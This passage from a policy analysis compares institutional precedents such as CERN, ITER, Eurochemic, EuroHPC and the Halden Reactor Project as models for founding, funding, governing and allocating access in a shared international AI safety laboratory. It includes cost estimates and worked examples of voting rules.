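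This legal form would appeal to an AI laboratory because the host state couldn't simply send police to seize model weights, or close the laboratory by changing national company law. But immunity would also protect the laboratory from people with valid claims. If a laboratory employee leaked the weights of a model lent by a developer, the developer couldn't sue in an ordinary court. Before lending a model, a developer would therefore want an arbitration clause and some assurance that the laboratory could pay damages.

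Immunity could also keep safety inspectors out. The ITER agreement therefore requires the organisation to obey French law on nuclear safety and licensing, so French inspectors oversee it despite its immunity. A convention for an AI laboratory could apply the host state's containment rules in the same way.

### From idea to operation

To found a treaty organisation, officials first negotiate a text. Ministers then sign it, which shows that their governments approve of it but usually doesn't bind them yet. Each state then ratifies the treaty through its own procedure for accepting it, often with a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. CERN needed seven states, including Switzerland, that together covered at least 75 per cent of the budget. ITER needed all seven of its parties, so any one of them could have held up the rest. Finally, the organisation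 and its host state conclude an agreement on matters such as premises, taxes and visas.

| Step | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Political proposal | June 1950, at a UNESCO conference in Florence | November 1985, at the Reagan–Gorbachev summit in Geneva |
| Joint preparatory work | Provisional council from May 1952 | Design work from 1988 |
| Choice of site | October 1952 | June 2005 |
| Signature of the treaty | 1 July 1953 | 21 November 2006 |
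| Entry into force | 29 September 1954 | 24 October 2007 |
| Host-state agreement | June 1955 | November 2007 |
| First operation | August 1957, first accelerator | Planned for 2034 |

CERN took 51 months to get from the UNESCO resolution to a treaty in force, and ITER took almost 22 years from the summit. Ratification took 15 months for CERN and 11 for ITER. Most of the rest of ITER's time went on designing the machine, finding partners and arguing over the site. An AI laboratory could avoid some of that delay because data centres are much easier to design than fusion reactors.

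CERN's founders began work before its founding convention was ratified. In February 1952, eleven governments signed a short agreement to set up a provisional council, and the agreement was in force by May. The council appointed the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi as secretary-general and divided the work among two groups for accelerators, one for the laboratory itself and one for theory. It chose Geneva as the site that October. Builders broke ground in May 1954, four months before the permanent organisation legally existed.

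The early start also improved the machine. In the summer of 1952, members of one accelerator group visited Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and learned of a new way to focus a particle beam. They then proposed an accelerator of 25 to 30 gigaelectronvolts instead of the planned 10, and the provisional council agreed. The 1953 convention specified only a machine of more than 10 gigaelectronvolts. An AI convention that fixed the number or type of chips would go out of date much faster than one for an accelerator, so its drafters would have even more reason to be vague.

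ITER's parties also arranged to begin before ratification, agreeing on the day they signed the treaty to apply it provisionally as far as their own laws allowed. Neither arrangement replaces ratification. Governments may provisionally pay for designs and a small staff, but many would hesitate to hand over a large share of the budget, and a developer might not trust a provisional body with its model weights.

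### A company with states behind it

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, belongs to a limited company under German law. Its shareholders are mostly research organisations chosen by their governments to represent them. The company signs contracts and hires people under German law, and it has no immunity, so anyone with a claim can sue it in a German court. A developer would find this reassuring, but a foreign government might worry that a German judge could order the company to hand over data.

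Registering a German company takes weeks, but agreeing on who will own it takes much longer. Governments had been preparing the XFEL together since 2005. The company was founded in autumn 2009, shortly before ministers signed an intergovernmental convention on 30 November to support it. The laser produced its first light in 2017.

States can also create a company by treaty and give it some of the protection of an international organisation, as they did with Eurochemic, a plant in Belgium for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 59 år 1958* (1958), a bill asking parliament to approve Swedish membership, sets out the terms. Eurochemic was a legal person under Belgian law except where its convention provided otherwise. Nobody could requisition, expropriate or confiscate its property. People could sue it, but nobody could enforce a court order against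 the installations and materials it needed for its work. It could recruit freely among citizens of the member countries.

These terms would suit an AI laboratory better than full immunity. The developer in the earlier example could win damages after a leak, but neither a creditor nor the host government could seize the computers or the weights.

Like any treaty organisation, Eurochemic had the disadvantage of needing ratification. Twelve countries signed the convention on 20 December 1957. It would enter into force once Belgium and enough other governments to cover 80 per cent of the share capital had ratified it. The Swedish government expected this to take most of 1958, and in the meantime a study group could spend up to 500,000 dollars on preparations. The convention entered into force in July 1959, nineteen months after signature.

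### An EU joint undertaking

An EU regulation created the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs supercomputers for Europe. EU treaties already allow the Council of the EU to create such bodies, so national parliaments didn't have to ratify anything. EuroHPC signs its own contracts, employs people under the EU's staff rules, and shares the EU's privileges and immunities. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2018, and the Council adopted it that September.

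Eight months is fast, but the Commission had to run EuroHPC until September 2020, when EuroHPC had enough staff and procedures to manage its own budget. The legal form also ties a laboratory to the EU. Countries such as Norway can take part, but the EU writes the rules, disputes go to the EU's courts, and the Commission has a large share of the votes. This would suit the European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues propose, but Canada, Japan and Singapore would have less reason to accept it for a laboratory they were supposed to own equally.

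### Halden, a shared safety laboratory without a treaty

The OECD Halden Reactor Project is the closest precedent for a shared AI safety laboratory. For sixty years, regulators, companies and research institutes from rival countries paid for experiments on why nuclear fuel fails and how reactor operators make mistakes. They did this without creating an international organisation. A Norwegian foundation, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), owned the reactor in the town of Halden and employed the staff.

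The Halden project was founded quickly. The OECD's forerunner set up a European nuclear agency, now the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), in February 1958, and joint research was among its earliest tasks, according to NEA. The Swedish bill of January 1958 mentions a forthcoming proposal for several countries to spend three years jointly operating the Halden reactor, which Norway was already building. In February the British prime minister told the House of Commons that the parties had not yet decided, as Hansard's *OEEC Atomic Energy Projects* records. Seven countries signed the founding agreement before the end of the year, and its members have revised and renewed it every three years since, NEA (2008) reported.

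Halden went from discussion to signature within a year, while Eurochemic, a project of the same organisation, was still waiting for parliamentary approval. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Eurochemic, which still had to build its plant, whereas Norway had already paid for Halden's reactor. A joint project can therefore start quickly if somebody already has the equipment.

#### What the members paid and got

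Norway paid the largest share of the programme's cost, about 30 per cent according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* or about 35 per cent according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*. The other members paid the rest, and some also sent researchers to work in Halden.

The American share shows why members thought the Halden project worth joining. Travers (1999), in *NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2000-2002*, told the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that 2.85 million dollars, 7 per cent of the cost, would buy them all the joint results of a three-year programme worth 40 million. The NRC had already used earlier results to update its computer codes for checking licence applications. Halden had tested fuel at very high burnup (after it had given up an unusually large amount of energy) before operators could use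 it that way commercially. Researchers also studied how people work with alarms and automatic systems in simulated control rooms.

Members could also commission their own experiments. The sponsor paid the full cost and decided whether the other members saw the data. An AI laboratory could offer developers the same arrangement for confidential tests of unreleased models. If it did so too often, though, the shared programme might shrink to the work that companies were willing to publish.

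An international board approved the programme and budget every year. Signatories had a vote on the board, while associates could attend but not vote. In 1999 the signatories included regulators, state research institutes and the power companies Électricité de France and British Energy. The reactor manufacturer General Electric was an associate. Regulators therefore planned safety research together with the companies they regulated. Many people want an AI laboratory to have this arrangement, while others fear it.

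#### How members came and went

The three-year renewals made it easy to join and leave. A member that lost interest could decline to sign the next agreement. The project began with seven countries. NRC (1996) counted 19, Travers counted 21 in 1999, and by 2008 there were 17. Denmark, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil all took part in 1999 but are missing from the current list in NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*, while China, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission have joined. The list still includes Russia, but as a suspended member.

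Membership also changed within the successor project on human factors, which started in 2021. IFE's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2022) lists France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories as parties. The June 2026 version has no French party and lists Canadian Nuclear Laboratories as an approved third party instead. A Czech institute that appears in the January 2025 version is also gone. The project still had 20 parties in 11 countries, including the United States and China.

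This flexibility helps explain how the project lasted so long with such a varied membership. It also meant nobody could count on a member's money for more than three years. Even within a period, the NRC signed only on the condition that Congress provided the funds.

#### Why the reactor closed

In 2018 a safety valve failed and the Halden reactor stopped. Suppliers needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a replacement, so the reactor couldn't have restarted before mid-2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Norway considers future of Halden research reactor*. Its operating licence was due to expire at the end of 2020, and IFE had to decide whether to apply for a new one.

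The valve would not have led IFE to close Halden if its finances had been sound. IFE had lost more than 18 million euros on its nuclear operations in seven years, and in 2018 it needed extraordinary funding from the Norwegian government. Its board concluded that a self-owning foundation couldn't bear the financial risk of running a reactor, and in June 2018 it decided to close Halden permanently. The decision belonged to IFE's board, even though many countries regarded the reactor as a strategic asset.

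I would put the failure down to a mismatch in the arrangement.

The members paid for research in three-year periods, while IFE bore the cost of a reactor that needed decades of upkeep. AI chips age faster than reactors, so the host of an AI laboratory would face the same problem sooner unless members also helped pay to replace the computers.

After the reactor closed, the fuel programme continued to examine material already irradiated there, doing some of the work in Sweden. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2026. IFE compiled decades of data into a database, which members received in 2024. IFE's *The Halden Project continues* explains that the work on control rooms had never depended on the reactor. That work became a separate project with a budget of 170 million Norwegian kroner (14.8 million euros) for 2024–2026, according to IFE.

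#### The contract behind a joint project

The NEA used the same legal form again after Halden closed, when it launched a framework for sharing the test reactors that remained in several countries. The *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* is a contract between organisations designated by their governments, and it needed only two signatures to take effect. It expressly states that it is not an international agreement, so it does not have to be ratified as a treaty.

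The agency holds the money and provides the secretariat, while the institutes that own the reactors carry out the experiments under their own countries' laws. Each party is responsible only for its own legal liabilities. French law governs the contract, and an arbitrator in Paris can settle a dispute if the parties to it agree. The contract took effect in October 2022, and in March 2024 the governing board unanimously extended it to March 2027.

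The liability rule is the hardest part to copy for AI. If model weights leaked from the host institute, the host alone would face the developer's claim. Few institutes could pay for the loss of a frontier model, so the members would have to insure the host or agree in advance to share the damages.

### The network that already exists

AI safety institutes already cooperate in the loosest of the five forms, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments established in November 2024. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government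 announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes what the members can agree to do together, which is to work out how to measure AI systems.

The network's members have run several joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led the testing of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The network has also published a list of automated evaluation practices its members agree on, along with questions they haven't settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI (2026) reported that the members met again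 in Seoul in 2026.

The network has no common budget or site, and it can't hire anyone or sign an agreement with a developer. The US government stopped companies from giving Britain's institute early access to their models even though both countries were members. But the network does bring together people who already know one another's methods. A leader or government from eight of its ten members, all except South Korea and the United States, also signed the September Call or the Paris Declaration.

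### Which form could open within a year?

If governments negotiated a treaty around today's AI models, it would probably be out of date by the time they ratified it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated, in *When AI builds itself*, that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that rate continues, the length will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months. The factor would be 8 over a year, about 13 over the 15 months between the signature of CERN's convention and its entry into force, and nearly 7,000 over the 51 months that CERN took in all. The last figure is not a forecast, since the trend may not hold and METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours.

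A treaty organisation is very unlikely to open within a year unless it starts as a provisional body, as CERN did. An EU joint undertaking could exist legally in that time, with the Commission acting on its behalf. So could a company, if one government set it up and let others buy shares later, though they might not like the terms.

A renewable joint project has the best chance of succeeding. It needs a contract, a few willing organisations, and a host that already has secure premises, computers and staff. Several members of the AI network have institutes that could serve as host, and the network's joint tests could form the start of a research programme. The laboratory could begin by working with open models and studying evaluation methods, which wouldn't require access to secret model weights.

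A joint project under a contract between institutes becomes less suitable as the laboratory acquires more that is worth stealing or seizing. Once it holds a developer's unreleased model, the members will care much more about which country's courts and police have power over the building, and the contract can't settle that question. The members could negotiate a convention while the joint project is running, as CERN's founders did, and include protections like Eurochemic's for the computers and model weights. If the negotiations failed, they would still have a working laboratory, but its survival would depend on the host, as Halden's did.

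## How members pay and vote

Halden's members funded research for three years at a time and left the host to keep the reactor running. A laboratory that owns its computers needs longer funding commitments, and the states that make them will want votes on how it spends the money. Existing organisations divide costs among their members by national income, negotiated shares or use.

### National income at CERN

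CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's contribution on the size of its economy. Every three years, the council calculates each state's average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. Each member's share of the budget is its average divided by the sum of all members' averages. Two-thirds of all members must approve this scale of contributions.

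The council may depart from the formula by capping the percentage that any one state pays towards a programme, or by adjusting the contribution of a state in special circumstances, such as a low income per head. If three members have incomes of 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 billion euros, they pay 60, 20 and 20 per cent under the formula. With a cap of 50 per cent, the largest member pays 50 per cent and the others pay 25 per cent each if they split the rest equally. The cap costs the smaller members money but makes the laboratory less dependent on one government.

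CERN members pay only towards the programmes they have joined, but each must join at least one in the basic programme. An AI laboratory could use the same rule for controversial work. A government that didn't want to fund tests of whether models can help design weapons could opt out of them and keep paying for the rest.

The formula is easy to apply because statistical offices already publish the figures, and nobody has to estimate how much each country benefits from the laboratory. However, a country with a large economy and few AI researchers would pay more than one with a small economy and many researchers, and its finance ministry might soon question the difference.

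### Negotiated shares at ITER

ITER's seven parties negotiated their shares of the cost. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which the EU takes part, pays 5/11 of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 1/11 each, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). The Commission also gives these shares as 50 and 10 per cent of the original estimate. These total 110 per cent because they include a 10 per cent reserve, split by the same formula, which the parties can raise if all agree. For the later phases, from operation to decommissioning, Euratom pays 34 per cent, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the other four 10 per cent each.

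South Korea therefore pays as much for construction as the United States, whose economy is many times larger. The preamble of the ITER agreement, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006) reproduces, helps explain the equal shares. In it, the parties promise to share the scientific and technological benefits equally, so each of the six gets all the knowledge for an eleventh of the price. An AI laboratory that gave every member the same results could also charge them equally, as long as its smallest members could afford it.

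Europe pays more for ITER because it got the site. In return for Japan giving up its own candidate site, Rokkasho, Euratom and Japan each agreed to put 339 million euros into joint fusion work on Japanese territory. Euratom also promised to support a Japanese nominee for director-general, to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify, and to let Japanese suppliers make a part of Europe's contribution worth about 10 per cent of the construction costs. Governments competing to host an AI laboratory could bargain in similar ways, and the published shares wouldn't show all the concessions.

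### Use and investment at Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964, based members' capital contributions on their use of the satellites. Under its 1971 agreement, a country responsible for 5 per cent of all use had to hold about 5 per cent of the capital, and the shares changed as traffic did.

Intelsat's rule suits a laboratory that sells a service. The Public AI Company that Tan and colleagues propose, for example, could charge each country according to how much its citizens use the shared model. In a safety laboratory, the rule would discourage members from running experiments, because those that ran many would pay most of the costs while the others could free-ride on the published results. Such a laboratory could still charge by use for confidential work, as Halden did for experiments that one member commissioned.

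Abecassis and colleagues list Intelsat among their precedents but lean towards CERN's proportional contributions. In their plan, members could give money, computing power, data or talent, and their licensing rights and access would grow with what they gave. Someone would have to decide how to value different kinds of contribution against each other, such as computing time against data.

### What payment in equipment did to ITER

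An in-kind contribution is equipment, staff or a service that a member gives instead of money. More than 80 per cent of the resources for building ITER are contributed in kind. The negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages and assigned them to the parties. Each party buys its parts through its own "domestic agency" and delivers them to France.

Governments like contributing components to the ITER fusion project because they can spend the money at home, where their companies learn to make them. Contributing in kind also moves the risk of overruns to the members, since a party that owes a magnet has to deliver it even if it costs twice the estimate. The drawback is that the total cost is spread across seven sets of national accounts.

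Paying in kind also weakens the people in charge. ITER's director-general has to ensure the quality of parts he doesn't buy. If one of them is late, he can't order it from another country's industry unless the council approves the change and the members concerned consent.

ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, has nine sectors, five made by Europe and four by South Korea. The last one reached the site in October 2026 after a 16-year effort, according to Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026). Workers can't close the ring until they have all nine. If each sector had a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all nine did would be 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. A single buyer would face the same odds but could move money or work to help the slowest supplier.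 The head of Europe's domestic agency said his team had drawn on Korea's experience, so the parties did help one another to some extent.

Tests in late 2021 found leaks in ITER's thermal shield, which insulates the magnets from heat. According to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver-plating, had cracked the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted out a module it had already installed. The newspaper puts the extra cost of the delay at about five billion euros.

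In July 2024 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, postponed the first plasma from 2025 to 2033 at the earliest, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*. 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* gives the resulting schedule as 2034 for the first experiments with hydrogen and deuterium, 2036 for full magnetic energy and 2039 for the deuterium-tritium fuel that is supposed to produce large amounts of power.

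It's hard to say how much of this delay in-kind supply caused. A factory can leave chlorine on a pipe under any payment system, and the first machine of its kind would probably have been late anyway. Assembly has also sped up. The sixth of the nine vessel modules went into the pit in July 2026, almost half a year early, and ITER now expects to install the last in mid-2027 instead of December. The consent rule is the clearest evidence against in-kind supply, because it makes a late part harder to replace.

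Members of an AI laboratory would mostly contribute computing time, staff and access to models. These contributions depend on one another less than the parts of a reactor do. If a Canadian data centre opened late, researchers could keep working in a Japanese one, unless they needed both to train a single model.

Valuing the contributions would be harder. If a member promises computing time worth 100 million euros and prices fall by 30 per cent a year, the same hours will be worth 49 million when delivered two years later. The agreement should therefore count computing time at its price on the day of delivery. Access to an unreleased model has no market price, so the laboratory would have to negotiate its value with the only party able to supply it.

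### What an AI laboratory would cost

Juijn and colleagues put the cost of their European laboratory at 31.5 billion euros for 2025–2028, made up as follows.

| Item | Main assumption | Billion euros over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 superchips at 65,000 euros each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | Mark-ups of 28% within racks and 15% between them | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 14 million euros per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | 6.5 |
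| Staff | 3,000 people at 500,000 euros a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | 0.07 euros per kilowatt-hour, at 80% utilisation | 1.5 |
| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | 1 |

The energy figure looks too high. With the assumed overhead for cooling and similar needs, the data centres would draw about 470 megawatts on average, and three years of electricity at the stated price would cost just under 0.9 billion. The difference is small compared with the cost of the chips.

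In *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up on the institution's design, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) keep the earlier estimate of 30 to 35 billion euros and assign about 25 billion of it to data centres. They warn that AI chips last only four years on average. Replacing the chips and their connections at that rate would cost 4.5 billion euros a year, equal to three years of staff costs.

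One proposal is for the laboratory to get most of its initial money from firm commitments by the EU, national governments and selected companies. Later it could also license its models, rent out spare computers, and let companies pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. A safety-only laboratory would have no models to license, so it would rely more on its members for money.

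Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost, in billions of US dollars, of single frontier projects rather than of a whole institution.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Both rows extend past trends. The cost of a training run starts at $480 million, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. The cost of a cluster starts at $3 billion, the cost of the hardware for Grok 3, and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. The training figures exclude salaries, and a leading company may do several such runs a year.

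Abecassis and colleagues repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method has significant limitations. They also report much higher forecasts, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected training runs to cost 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026, at least four times their own figure for that year. Members who agreed on a fixed budget for frontier training would be gambling heavily on which forecast was right.

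The European plan would cost about 10.5 billion euros a year, several times the budget of CERN, its namesake, which spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The laboratory's yearly cost would still be less than 2 per cent of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The companies' figure covers all their capital spending, but even a fraction of it is far more than any group of middle powers has offered to pay.

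### Why safety research could be cheaper

A laboratory that only does safety research doesn't have to match those budgets, because it can mostly work on models that others have trained. It needs enough computers to run large models and experiment on them, but not to train a new frontier model every year.

A shared laboratory with 10,000 superchips and 300 staff would have a twentieth of the chips and a tenth of the staff in the European plan. Scaling down the figures of Juijn and colleagues gives a cost of about 1.8 billion euros over three years: about 1.23 billion for the data centre, 0.45 billion for staff, and 0.13 billion for energy and other operations. Ten members could cover the annual cost of 600 million by paying an average of 60 million each.

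The estimate is rough, and some costs wouldn't shrink in proportion. A secure building needs guards and isolated networks whether it holds one dangerous model or twenty. Interpretability research on the largest models may also need far more computing power. Most of all, the low price depends on companies providing access to their models cheaply or free. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to pay them, work on weaker models or train its own.

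### British money and company credits

The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, is one of two British schemes that already combine public money with contributions from other organisations. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with 15 million pounds and partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It offers researchers grants and computing time. The partners did not have to build a laboratory or sign a treaty, but they own nothing together, and the AI Security Institute, a British state body, runs the fund.

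The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October 2026, depends much more on companies. It will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's half consists of credits for computing and models, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's half consists of model credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee that includes people from industry.

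As much as two-thirds of the announced support is therefore in kind, so the laboratory can't spend it freely. For example, it can use OpenAI's credits only with OpenAI, not for salaries or laboratory equipment. If the companies value the credits at their usual prices, the contribution costs them less than 200 million pounds, because running a model one more time is cheap compared with training it.

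This bargain seems reasonable for a national body that mainly uses AI against disease, but it would be riskier for a shared laboratory that mainly tests its donors' models. A company that disliked a result could decline to renew its credits, so the founders would want binding multi-year commitments and enough government cash to keep the staff employed if a company pulled out.

### How councils vote

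CERN gives every member one vote, however much it pays. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and appointing a director-general needs two-thirds of all members. In a council of 24, a director-general therefore needs 16 votes regardless of attendance, but the budget needs only 12 if 18 members vote. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its combined contributions for the current year and the year before, unless the other members decide that the failure to pay was beyond its control.

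CERN also links votes to payment through its programmes. A member usually can't vote on the details of a programme it hasn't joined. Where a decision about a programme needs two-thirds of all members, it also needs two-thirds of the participants, a rule known as a double majority. This prevents states that pay nothing for a programme from redesigning it against the wishes of those that pay for it.

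ITER requires unanimity for the biggest decisions, including the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the appointment of the director-general and the voting system itself. Any of the seven members can therefore refuse to pay more than it agreed to. On other matters, such as the annual budget, the members first seek consensus. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution.

The draft rules of 2006 gave Euratom three votes during construction and the six other parties one each. A decision needed six of the nine votes, so the other six could pass one without Euratom, but Euratom and any one partner could block it. For the operating phase, the drafters gave Euratom six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the other four parties two each. A decision would then need 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States would have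 12 votes together but would still need a fourth member.

The European Commission said the voting weights were meant to reflect contributions without letting one member dominate. Euratom pays 45 per cent of the construction costs but has a third of the votes. Large contributors to an AI laboratory might also have to accept a smaller share of the votes than of the costs to attract small contributors.

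Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment, but no governor on its board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. An important decision passed if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their investment. The second route prevented a few large investors from blocking everyone else.

### Six members and a billion euros

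An invented laboratory shows how much the rule matters. It has six members and a yearly budget of 1 billion euros.

| Member | Share of budget | Yearly payment (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 300 |
| B | 25% | 250 |
| C | 15% | 150 |
| D | 12% | 120 |
| E | 10% | 100 |
| F | 8% | 80 |

Suppose every important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and each of the six members has one vote. Any four members can then pass a decision, and any three can block it. D, E and F can stop a project although together they pay only 30 per cent of the budget. C, D, E and F can also approve a project that A and B oppose, although A and B pay 55 per cent. A and B would be unlikely to sign a convention with these rules without some protection for their money.

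If votes follow contributions, a proposal needs at least 66.7 per cent of the vote to pass, and members with more than 33.3 per cent can block it. A can't block a proposal alone, because the others have 70 per cent, but it can with any other member, even F, since the two have 38 per cent together. B can block one with C, D or E, but not with F, because B and F have only 33 per cent. D, E and F can no longer block one together. A, B and D, with 67 per cent, can now outvote the other three, so half the members could have to pay for a programme they opposed.

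Under a double majority, a proposal passes if at least four members vote for it and those members together contribute at least two-thirds of the money. The next table shows how many of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal under each rule.

| Rule | Who can block | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds by headcount | Any three members | 22 |
| Two-thirds by contribution | A with anyone; B with C, D or E; C and D with E or F | 16 |
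| Both | Any three members; A with anyone; B with C, D or E | 14 |
| Unanimity | Anyone | 1 |

The double majority protects both large and small members, and in this example it passes only slightly fewer combinations than weighted voting. Unanimity is far more restrictive, but it makes sense for raising the total that members have to pay, and CERN also uses it to admit new states. If a laboratory needed unanimity to choose its experiments, any member could block those it found uncomfortable, and very few of them would be done.

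These counts treat every combination as equally likely, but countries with close ties tend to vote together. The table also leaves out the influence A has because it could leave and take 300 million euros a year out of the budget. F can threaten to leave too, but the others could replace its 80 million much more easily.

### The boards in CFG's plan

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Member Representative Board, which corresponds to a council. Each state would nominate one political representative, and the board would have to approve each nominee by a supermajority. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. Companies could advise but not vote.

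Voting power would depend partly on investment, though Petropoulos and colleagues do not specify how much, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. One possible formula gives member *i* a share of the votes equal to *a*/*n* + (1 − *a*)*s*ᵢ, where *n* is the number of members, *s*ᵢ is the member's share of the budget and *a* is the fraction of the votes that all members divide equally. If *a* is one half, member A of the invented laboratory would have 23.3 per cent of the votes and member F 12.3 per cent. With a two-thirds threshold, the same groups could block a decision as under the double majority, but the laboratory would need only one count. Other budgets would give other results.

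For strategic decisions, they also suggest a different double majority, which requires a supermajority of all full members and a supermajority of the founders. This would let the founders protect the original mission, but it would also give later members permanently less influence, even if they came to pay more than some of the founders.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives.

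- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and publish parts of its audits. It would also draw up a plan for changing the governance as AI becomes more capable. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the representatives' approval.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which research to scale up and how widely to release models. It would help the management write a safety and security framework, and would audit how well the laboratory followed it.

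Governments would need such advice, since few ministers can judge whether a model is safe to release. But the second board would be checking compliance with rules it had helped to write, so it might be slow to notice flaws in them. An auditor from outside the laboratory would be better placed to find those flaws. Letting members of the first board nominate their successors would preserve experience, but they might keep choosing people who agree with them.

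### What to leave to the director

In this plan, an executive director would run the laboratory and could appoint and dismiss the four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations. The representatives would choose the executive director and receive quarterly reports, but stay out of daily business. Petropoulos and colleagues take this division of responsibilities from the European Space Agency. They fear that governments able to influence the funding of individual programmes would favour the ones that benefit their own industries.

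At CERN and ITER, a council decides on programmes and budgets, and a director-general manages the work. Both organizations' founding agreements forbid the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government. In an AI laboratory, this rule would protect evaluators from government pressure when they test a company from their own country.

CERN's council can dismiss a director by a two-thirds majority of all members. ITER's council needs unanimity to replace its director-general, so a single member could keep a failing one in office until the end of a five-year term. CERN's rule seems better for an AI laboratory, where one person might be responsible for containing a dangerous model.

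Emergencies need a separate rule. Supermajorities make it hard to change course, which members usually want when their money is at stake, but they would also let a blocking minority keep an experiment with a dangerous model running. The convention should let the director halt an experiment alone and require a council vote to restart it. In the invented laboratory, A and F could then block a restart, but they couldn't keep an experiment running against the director's judgement. The European Commission's text of the ITER agreement is a partial precedent. It makes the director-general responsible for safety and requires the host party's consent to council decisions on safety and licensing. An AI laboratory should require the host's consent to restart an experiment but not to stop one.

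## Access to models, computing power and results

The director who can halt an experiment usually also decides who may run one. At an AI laboratory, a visiting researcher studying whether a new model hides its intentions from users would need the director's permission, computing power, access to the model, which may belong to a company, and the right to publish her results. Existing laboratories and CFG's plans for a European one suggest that different people would control these.

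| Access to | Who grants it | On what test | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises and computers | The director, advised by reviewers | Scientific merit, each member's share of the time, security checks | The director or the council; the host state, by refusing a visa |
| A company's model | The company | Whether it trusts the laboratory's security and the contract | The company or its government |
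| A model the laboratory trained | The members' representatives, advised by experts | How dangerous the model is | The representatives, unless the weights are already public |
| Findings | The management, under rules in the convention | Whether publication would help attackers | Nobody, after publication |

The members control their own computers and models but not a company's model, and nobody can take back a finding once it is public.

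### Time on the machines

Large research facilities get more requests for time than they can grant. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray source in Grenoble funded by several governments, panels of outside experts rank scientists' proposals by merit. Successful applicants pay nothing but have to publish their results. Companies that want to keep their results secret can buy time. The managers also compare each member country's share of the time with its share of the budget, so that no government pays for years while its scientists get little time.

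LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, allocates computing time by explicit quotas. EuroHPC paid about half the cost and awards half the time through Europe-wide competitions. The countries that paid the rest divide the other half in proportion to their payments, and each distributes its share as it likes.

LUMI's rule would suit a shared AI laboratory because finance ministries could see what they were getting. If the invented six-member laboratory had 10,000 superchips and reserved half for national quotas, member F, which pays 8 per cent, could always count on 400 chips, and A on 1,500. But if F's researchers wanted 2,000 chips for a month, they would use up five months of their quota at once and have to borrow the time from other members. Competitive allocation works better for large experiments, since a panel can give one good proposal a fifth of the machine.

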